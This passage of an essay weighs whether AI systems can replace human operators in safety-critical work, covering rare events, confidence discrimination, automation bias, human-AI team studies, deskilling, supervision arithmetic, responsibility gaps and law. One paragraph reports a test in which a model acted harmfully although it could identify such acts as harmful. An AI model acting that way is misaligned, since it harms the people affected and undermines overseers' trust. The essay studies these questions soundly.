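The calculation assumes that each fix covers one kind of surprise. A model that learns something general, such as slowing down when another vehicle behaves oddly, might handle thousands of kinds it has never met. The case for scale therefore depends on whether larger models generalise in this way. Waymo's injury record suggests that its cars generalise well enough to beat ordinary drivers by a wide margin. But a second Waymo hit the same towed pickup within minutes of the first, so some odd cases still needed a specific correction. Waymo also hasn't driven far enough to show how much of the risk of death comes from rare situations.

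Training data, however much is collected, can't include events that haven't happened yet. Distribution shift will continue as long as airlines buy new aircraft, cities change their roads and opponents change their tactics. A larger model may adapt better than a smaller one, and frequent retraining keeps it from being out of date for as long. But each retrained version is a new one to test, and retraining comes too late to help the first person who meets a new situation.

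### Confident mistakes

A system that recognised when it could not handle a situation could hand over to its fallback, which would make rare events much less dangerous. To do this, it has to be less confident in the cases it gets wrong than in those it gets right. Good calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches the success rate, does not guarantee this. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for choosing which cases to pass to a person.

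Rabanser and colleagues call this discrimination, and measure it by how often an agent is more confident in a success than in a failure. It generally improved on τ-bench, but not on the more varied tasks in GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. If the same holds for operators' work, a system may make fewer errors without getting better at knowing when to ask for help, and it would then make the remaining errors without asking.

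### Sorting the limits

Some of these weaknesses will probably shrink as developers train larger models on more data. Others require work on the particular system being used, and a few have little to do with how capable the system is.

| Limit | Does scale help? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge or planning skill | Yes, strongly | Practice in a realistic simulator |
| Unfamiliar situations | Yes, though the rarest are hard to test | A tight operating domain and a working fallback |
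| Varying results from the same input | Little so far | Fixed procedures, with repeated runs in testing |
| Failing to notice its own mistakes | Unevenly | Independent checks, such as radar |
| Missing information | No | Connections to live data |
| Too many requests for help at once | Partly, by making requests rarer | Enough staff for the worst day |
| Harmful choices despite knowing better | Not reliably | Training and controls aimed at behaviour |
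| Lack of legal authority | No | A decision by governments or employers |

The border between the first two groups is uncertain and has already moved. In 2021 Cummings described reasoning about unfamiliar situations as beyond AI's reach, but ARC-AGI-3 suggests that this limit was mostly a matter of capability. Inconsistency between runs could also disappear if models become accurate enough, but even a very large model can't make up for missing information.

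A model can understand a rule and still break it, so harmful choices need separate treatment. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had acted harmfully in a test, even though it could often identify such acts as harmful when asked separately. Exams test what a model knows, so a better score would not detect this problem. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models broke fewer rules, so training seems to help, but they studied customer service errors, not deliberate attacks.

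Scale makes one part of proof harder, so proof doesn't fit neatly into the table. By the rule of three, confirming that a larger model makes a hundredth as many serious errors takes a hundred times as many test decisions.

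## Whether people and AI together do better than either alone

More than 40 years of research suggests that adding a person to an AI system often doesn't improve the result. Supervised autonomy and the assistant view both rely on that improvement. So does the obvious precaution of having a person watch the system if testing can't rule out its remaining errors and larger models won't remove them all.

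### The ironies of automation

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It is mainly about industrial plants that run automatically until something goes wrong.

Her argument begins with designers who think operators are unreliable and want to get rid of them. The designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. These remaining tasks are often the hardest, and the operator no longer has the easy ones to practise on.

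Operators need practice because their skills fade without it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and then corrects too far the other way. Someone who has spent years watching a machine do this may have become a novice again. They can't easily tell whether a strange reading means the plant is faulty or their last adjustment was wrong. Yet people usually take over because something has failed, so they need more skill than they would in normal operation.

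Operators who take over also need to know what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

People also struggle to monitor an automated system for trouble. Studies of vigilance published in 1950 suggested that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for judging which of its decisions to reject.

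Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on supervisors who had learned their skills by doing the work by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves the hardest cases to the operator is strongest where the machine can't handle abnormal conditions. If the machine handles them better than a person would, the operator no longer gets those cases. Supporters of replacement can therefore accept nearly everything Bainbridge wrote and conclude that nobody should rely on a human supervisor.

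### Automation bias and slow takeover

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Cologne asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced graded 82% and 46% correctly, respectively.

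Taking over also takes time. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked drivers to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about half a mile in 26 seconds. People respond faster in an emergency, often within three seconds, but a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is wrong. In an earlier study at the University of Leeds, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

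The loss of Air France flight 447 shows how these problems combine. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at night with unreliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. Less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

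French investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, which the pilot then had to do without warning. The flight director, a display that shows pilots where to point the nose, also disappeared and came back several times, and at times it showed a nose-up command. The investigators thought this might have influenced the pilot. A single accident can't show how often people fail when they take over from automation.

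### Experiments on people working with AI

Researchers can test whether a person with AI does better than the same person alone, or whether the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. The second test is much harder to pass, and it is the one that matters for deciding whether to keep a human supervisor.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary, so that they could compare different tasks. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. The results depended heavily on the conditions:

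| Condition | Team compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| The person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than the person | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Person and AI had separate subtasks | +0.22 (only four results; could be chance) |

In one study, for example, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If that is right, a supervisor who improves results today may make them worse once the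 AI is better at the task than the supervisor.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, but generative AI has not changed the result. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 420 papers, almost none of which had been in their earlier review. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. But it would take many errors in the same direction to produce the same pattern by accident.

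*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, and calls this synergy. But that figure compares them with people working alone, so it doesn't show whether they also did better than AI alone. The study's more useful finding for employers is that skill at a task is only moderately related to skill at working with AI. The best controller may not be the best supervisor of a machine, so a centre would have to test candidates with the system they would supervise.

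None of this research establishes whether operators and AI do better together than either would alone. The tasks were mostly short, and many participants were members of the public doing paid work online. Researchers also learn which of the two is better alone only after the experiment, whereas an employer has to choose in advance. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 papers on human-AI teams into five quite different types of team, and doubt that findings about one type apply to another.

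Participants also had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. In the typical study, participants completed one session of about 30 trials and never learned whether their answers were right. Only ten studies gave this feedback. In those studies, teams outperformed the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.12 standard deviations, while teams without feedback fell short by 0.17. Explanations from the AI seemed to help only people who also got feedback (+0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without).

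These differences are tentative, because the positive figures could be due to chance and no study had randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. If feedback does matter, air traffic controllers are better placed to learn than negotiators, because controllers soon see whether two aircraft stayed apart, while negotiators may never find out whether the advice they rejected was good.

### Do people lose their skills?

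The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. The 19 very experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients about three months later.

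The drop is probably not just chance, since the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many of the examinations in the study as before. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no record of how long they looked. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients differed between the two periods in ways that statistical adjustment may not fully correct.

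On days with AI, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was still below their rate before AI was introduced, even though an earlier trial had found that the software raised detection by about a fifth. The doctors may have lost so much skill in three months that even the AI couldn't make up for it, but it seems at least as likely that something else had changed, such as the patients or the pace of work.

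A longer study, however, found no decline in doctors' performance when they worked without AI. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and more than 4,700 matched examinations. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better, while weaker ones stayed about the same. Okumura's team included developers of the AI system, so an independent study would be more convincing.

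Evidence from pilots is more relevant to operators. In 2014 Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Two years later, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann reported a test in which 126 pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. These studies suggest that skills fade without practice, some faster than others.

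### The arithmetic of supervision

Suppose an AI system makes the wrong decision with probability e. A supervisor corrects a share c of its errors, but also replaces a share f of its correct decisions with wrong ones. The error rate of the two together is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the errors that the supervisor misses, and the second is the errors that the supervisor adds. The total is lower than e only if:

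ec > (1 − e)f

A system that is wrong once in 1,000 decisions makes 100 errors in 100,000. If a very good supervisor corrects 90 of those errors but also wrongly overrides one in 1,000 of the correct decisions, the supervisor adds about 100 new errors. The total is then about 110, more than the system would have made alone. This supervisor reduces the total only if they wrongly override fewer than about 9 in 10,000 correct decisions.

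| AI's error rate | Most wrongful overrides allowed if the supervisor corrects 90% of errors | If the supervisor corrects 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 18 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 198 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,110 | 1 in 1,998 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 11,110 | 1 in 19,998 |

The fake review and bird tasks fit this arithmetic. The AI made 27 errors per 100 answers on each task. On the bird task, the team made 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's errors. On the review task, the team made 31, so people introduced four more errors than they corrected.

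In practice, c also depends on e. If a system makes one decision a minute and gets one in 1,000 wrong, the supervisor will see an error about once every 17 hours. According to Bainbridge, nobody can watch attentively for that long, so c will probably fall as the AI improves.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is often wrong. If a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful override, the supervisor in the example can wrongly override up to 9% of correct decisions and still reduce total harm. For example, an air traffic controller who stops a safe climb wastes some fuel, but one who misses a conflict may let two aircraft collide. This is a good argument for giving supervisors a safe way to intervene, such as holding an aircraft at its current altitude. The argument doesn't apply when the override is itself dangerous, as it was when the operators at Three Mile Island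 cut the flow from the emergency pumps.

A person can also avoid wrongly overriding the system by responding only to its requests for help, as Waymo's remote staff do. But that person won't catch errors that the system doesn't detect.

### Hurricane forecasts in 2026

Hurricane forecasting is a rare case with records of both what an AI recommended and what experts decided after seeing it. Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center study the output of many models, including Google DeepMind's, and then issue the official forecast.

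DeepMind's hurricane model, working alone, has predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecast. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September, its errors were as much as 30% smaller five days ahead. It was also more accurate for most lead times in 2025. In predicting storms' strength, it only kept pace with the specialists.

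The model also did well in October, when Hurricane Isaias hit Florida. Conventional models first predicted landfall in south-eastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. That is only one Atlantic storm, and the overall comparison probably rests mostly on the Pacific, since the season had 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific and 10 in the Atlantic, according to Commander (2026), in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*.

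On track accuracy, the specialists seem to be in the same position as the people who judged hotel reviews. But they also aim for steady forecasts. A model may move a storm's predicted path back and forth every six or twelve hours, while the specialists shift theirs gradually until they are sure the change is real. Local 10 explains that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness. A mayor can't order an evacuation in the morning, cancel it at noon and order it again in the evening. Part of the 30% gap is therefore deliberate, though the published figures don't show how much.

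Forecasts of Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, show that consistency can matter as well as average error. DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its forecasts jumped around before settling on the storm's shift to the east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, thought the official forecast had found the right track sooner.

A program could also smooth out the jumps, for instance by averaging the model's last few forecasts. The fairest test would compare the specialists with a smoothed version of DeepMind's track rather than the raw one. If they did worse than the smoothed version too, consistency would be a weak reason to let them adjust the track.

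The case for human specialists is stronger in the work the model doesn't do. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, points out that an algorithm doesn't use live data from aircraft and satellites to work out a storm's current structure. Specialists also decide which models to rely on when one suddenly changes its forecast. Brown concludes that the specialist is "more important than ever". That may be true of the whole job, but the track record doesn't support it for predicting a storm's path.

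### Designs that keep people useful

One way to use these results is to split the work. The model could forecast the storm's track while specialists judge its structure and decide how to word the warnings, so that each does what it does best and nobody has to check a better forecaster's work. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams with some division of labour did better than other teams, both when compared with people alone and when compared with whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The studies differed in other ways, so the division may not be the cause. Splitting the work also means that neither part gets a second check.

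Designers can also improve how a system alerts its operator. A staged alert starts with a mild warning and becomes more urgent as the danger grows, which gives the operator time to work out what is happening. In 1988 Robert Sorkin and colleagues found that people who were also doing another task divided their attention better with alarms that showed how likely a problem was than with simple on-off alarms. But early warnings are more often false, and dispatchers in the Danish cardiac arrest trial got little benefit from alerts that were mostly wrong. Bainbridge adds that an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. The controller should therefore show how much it is compensating, not just whether the output is normal.

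Even correct advice can fail to help an operator. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes looking for such failures before anyone builds the system. Engineers list each point at which the machine passes something to a person, ask what could go wrong there, and trace the consequences. In the paper's invented example, software suggests where to fit an emergency landing into an airport's queue. The suggestion might keep changing or take too long to understand. After a few such experiences, a controller might start ignoring the software, or accept its suggestions without understanding them. The example illustrates the method but does not test whether it prevents accidents.

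Drills address the loss of practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or use a simulator if that is too risky. In 2013 the FAA encouraged American airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. The results for short-haul and long-haul pilots suggest that regular practice works, although the two groups also differed in the aircraft they flew.

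Practice on the real system has a cost if the machine is the better operator. Suppose people make ten times as many errors as the machine and take over for 5% of the time. The total number of errors, relative to people working alone, is:

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145

That is 45% more than the 0.1 the machine would make alone. Simulators avoid this increase, but they can't include faults nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted operators to practise solving unfamiliar problems instead of memorising responses.

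A drill should also test whether the fallback to manual control works. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI controller run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. If such a controller stayed in charge for years, some of the staff might never have run that equipment by hand. Managers could switch it off on a quiet day, with the plant's separate safety systems still active, and time how long the newest shift took to steady the process. If that took an hour and the plant could become dangerous in ten minutes, the written instruction to "switch to manual" would not work as a fallback.

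Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that people in medicine and war should at first think of opaque autonomous systems much as they think of working dogs. A handler can't inspect a dog's reasoning, but learns from long experience what the dog can do and when not to send it in. Wood also separates trust in a system's performance from trust in its moral conduct. For example, a drone that reliably hits its targets may still be a poor choice near civilians if it takes no account of them.

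The analogy is useful because it makes the person responsible for deciding when to use the system, which allows more time than catching its errors as they happen. It fits less well when a developer replaces the model every month, because a handler's experience with the old version may not apply to the new one. Wood accepts that the comparison is imperfect and argues for it on philosophical grounds. Nobody appears to have tested whether people trained as handlers do better than ordinary supervisors. A simulator trial could test this by giving both groups the same system and updating it halfway through.

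## Who answers for a decision made without an operator

A handler who sends a dog into a collapsed building answers for what it does there. It is harder to say who answers for an AI system that acts without an operator, and making the system more skilled doesn't resolve this. A machine that made fewer fatal mistakes than any human controller would still make some, and the families of the dead would want to know why the mistakes happened, who was to blame and who would pay.

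### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to act differently.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own behaviour, so its maker can't predict what it will do in a particular case.
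3. The operator often can't supervise it, because it works too fast, has information the operator lacks, or serves places with no expert.
4. In such cases neither the maker nor the operator has enough control, so neither is responsible for what the machine does.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns how people move around an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but could not have foreseen this failure. Another is a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to check each diagnosis would defeat its purpose.

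Developers usually stop training a model before they release it, so few systems used in dangerous work keep learning in use. But a trained network can still behave in ways its developers didn't expect, so the argument needs only a small correction.

The claim about control is weaker. A haulier who sends out 100 lorries with worn brakes can't predict which one will crash, but is still responsible when one does. Similarly, a company that releases a system knowing its error rate can be held responsible for releasing it. Matthias rejects such statistics because they don't guarantee that a particular lift will work. That is a reason not to blame the maker for failing to predict a particular error, but the maker is still responsible for choosing to take the risk.

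If the company took every reasonable precaution and the machine does better than people, a death that still occurs may be nobody's fault. Matthias accepts this for ordinary accidents. When a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost.

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no such gap, because holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new machines. The law offers a more practical reply. Courts can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt revised liability rules that extend this to software, including AI. Under these rules, a court may presume a defect if the system is so complex that the victim would struggle to prove one.

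Compensation resolves only one of the family's questions. A company can pay for a death without explaining it, and to convict, criminal courts generally need to find that a person knew of the danger or was negligent.

### Tracking, tracing and the last ambulance

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions a system must meet for people to remain in control of it and responsible for it. They started from the debate about weapons but wanted the conditions to apply wherever lives are at stake.

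The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognize that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Nobody has to approve each decision, but having someone present is not enough, since that person might only press a button whenever a light comes on.

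Suppose an AI system controls a town's last free ambulance when two people call at once:

| Caller | Chance of survival if the ambulance comes now | Chance if it goes to the other caller first |
|---|---|---|
| Man with chest pain | 80% | 70% |
| Woman bleeding heavily | 50% | 20% |

The expected number of survivors is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 if the ambulance goes to the man and 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 if it goes to the woman. A system that helped whoever was most likely to survive would choose the man. If the town wants to save as many lives as possible, that system fails the tracking condition.

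A system can also make the right choice for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background. The ambulance system might similarly have learned that people who call from landlines tend to be sicker, because older people are more likely to have them. Engineers can check for this by replaying a call twice, once with only the type of phone changed and once with only the bleeding made worse. Only the second change should be able to affect the decision.

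The tracking condition doesn't settle which reasons should count. Some people would give priority to the younger caller, and others would find that unjust. A dispatcher choosing alone may never state a rule, but a town that automates the choice has to write one down, and its residents can debate it in advance.

The tracing condition can fail even if everyone means well. The developers might know that the system misjudges callers who slur their words, but assume that the ambulance service will deal with it. The service's managers might accept responsibility for every dispatch but believe the system works for every caller. Then nobody both knows about the problem and feels responsible for it. The service could fix this by putting in charge a medical director who has seen the error rates, can switch the system off, and expects to explain any deaths to the families.

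The two conditions therefore allow replacement in principle, and they rule out some systems that have a human operator. They are less useful for approving a particular product, because they set no threshold for how responsive a system has to be. Meeting them also doesn't make a system good, since people can be in full control of a machine that does something wrong.

Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. When two callers need the same ambulance, one may die whichever the dispatcher chooses, and a dispatcher who chose correctly may still feel guilty for years. Giving the choice to a machine could spare the dispatcher that guilt. The argument is humane when applied to dispatchers, but it shouldn't extend to the officials who decided how many ambulances the town could afford, because they would also benefit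 if nobody seemed responsible.

### The person who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, the blame may fall on a person who had limited control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this person after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming this person protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island, where operators cut the flow of cooling water. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging but had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error.

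Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. If an autopilot gives the pilot the required time to take over, it has officially worked correctly, even if the pilot had little chance of understanding the problem. The pilot is then the only part of the system that can have failed.

This evidence comes from a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it doesn't show how often operators get undeserved blame. Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The manufacturer got the blame, partly because months of inquiries had established the software fault before the story became public.

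The best-known test case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software was travelling at 45 miles an hour, with an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to supervise. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking and relied on Vasquez to intervene.

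The car's operator was looking down. She looked up about a second before the car hit and killed Herzberg, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its test drivers ineffectively, and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. They attributed these failings at the company to an inadequate safety culture.

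Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. Police said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages while the show played on another phone. They also said Uber should share the blame because it had removed the second employee, who might have helped. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

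Tempe fits Elish's description only in part, because Vasquez had some control. A car going 45 miles an hour covers about 370 feet in 5.6 seconds. A driver who takes a second and a half to react can stop on a dry road in about 200 feet. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, but it also called her distraction a typical effect of automation. Uber gave her a job that people predictably do badly, and removed equipment that might have made up for it. She deserved some of the blame, but the criminal court dealt only with her.

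Civil courts can divide responsibility more finely. In August 2025 a Miami jury found a driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed a woman after the driver reached for a dropped phone. The jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

### Oversight in name only

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticize companies and governments that use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without showing that the person has any effect. They compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment. The paper is an argument based on earlier research and doesn't measure how common the practice is.

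Measuring how long supervisors spend on each decision is often enough to show whether they are really reviewing it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 computer-flagged claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A manager can also plant known errors among the system's recommendations and count how many the supervisors catch.

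The law can encourage token supervision. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only when a decision is based *solely* on automated processing. An organisation might therefore avoid the obligations these rights create by having a person approve each decision. The EU's highest court limited this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Anyone challenging a decision would still have to find out how much the human reviewer had contributed.

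### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include systems that rank emergency calls or dispatch ambulances, and safety components in electricity supply and road traffic. Under Article 14, developers must design such systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act does not ban full automation, as Sharma and Pursiainen point out, but someone must be able to step in.

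These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July moved the date for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives a committee time to publish compliance standards. Aircraft and cars come mostly under their own safety laws.

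Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that wants to put a self-driving car on the road must become its "authorised self-driving entity" and answer for how the car drives. The government's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver meets. A company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds safety information, and the penalties are heavier if someone then dies. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

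The British law also reduces the risk of a moral crumple zone. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way it drives. If the car signals them to take over, they become responsible again after a set period, so their protection depends heavily on whether that period is long enough. When a car carries only passengers, a licensed company has to oversee the journey.

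American states disagree about whether a car needs a driver. In Texas, which allows driverless cars, the owner of the driving system counts as the operator for traffic offences. A 2025 law also requires companies to get state authorisation before running commercial driverless services. California issues permits too, but for years its police could not ticket a car without a driver. In September 2025 officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and could only contact the company. Since July 2026 California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, though this isn't a fine. New York has required a person at the wheel during tests, and in February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow driverless taxis outside New York City.

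Britain, Texas and California let AI replace drivers on the road and hold a company accountable, while New York has kept human drivers. The EU's rules for high-risk systems fit supervised autonomy best. They could do harm if a service complied by giving an overworked dispatcher a stop button, since the dispatcher might then take the blame for decisions that nobody could check in time.

### Trust and evidence

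Surveys suggest that people are likely both to refuse safer machines and to rely on worse ones. In a survey that the American motoring organisation AAA published in February 2025, 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car to carry them, and about six in ten said they would be afraid. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and reported in 2025 that 46% were willing to trust AI. But two-thirds of the employees who used it at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy.

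In experiments, people often trust machines more than they should. Shruthi Shekar, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues reported in 2025 that 300 people struggled to tell AI medical answers from doctors' answers, and trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors'. In a 2024 study led by Colin Holbrook, people in a simulated drone mission decided whether to fire at targets. When a robot's advice contradicted their decision, they usually changed it, although the advice was random.

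People may doubt a machine even less in an emergency. In 2016 researchers at Georgia Tech filled a corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed a robot towards an exit, although half had just watched it get lost. They knew they were in a study and may have assumed it was safe. But the result is a reason not to use surveys to predict what frightened people will do.

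Trust is useful only if it depends on how well the system works. An advertising campaign that raised the share of drivers who trust self-driving cars from 13% to 60% would help passengers if the company had a good safety record and endanger them if it had a bad one. A person calling for an ambulance can't look up error rates or choose another service, so someone independent has to check the system beforehand and publish the results for each version.

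Companies also have to report their failures honestly. After its car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. In 2024 it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. A company that lies like that should risk losing its permission to replace operators, just as an operator would risk losing their licence.

### A human decision or a safer one

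Some people would object to a machine's decision even if it were safer and somebody answered for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report the view that it is wrong in principle for a machine to control whether a human being lives or dies. The Holy See has expressed this view about weapons. A person can understand what death means and show mercy, and being judged by someone who shares your vulnerability may be part of being treated with respect.

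This objection is strongest when a machine chooses whom to kill. It is weaker for an ambulance system, which targets nobody and decides whom to help first. A caller may still want to explain the situation to a person, and that wish deserves weight even if talking to one doesn't improve the caller's chances.

Those who want the safer decision can object that insisting on a human one may put other people at risk. Suppose dispatchers send the last ambulance to the wrong caller in 5 cases out of 1,000, and a machine does so in 3. Insisting on dispatchers would then cause two more wrong choices per 1,000 cases. A patient who prefers a human surgeon with a slightly worse record accepts the risk personally, but a caller who insists on a human dispatcher also imposes it on the other caller, who has not agreed to it.

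An average error rate, though, isn't enough to show that a machine would make safer decisions for every caller. A machine that made 3 errors per 1,000 overall might make 10 per 1,000 for callers with strong accents, who would be safer with a dispatcher. They could fairly object to being put at greater risk to make other callers safer. The service would have to publish results for such groups and either correct the fault or send their calls to dispatchers.

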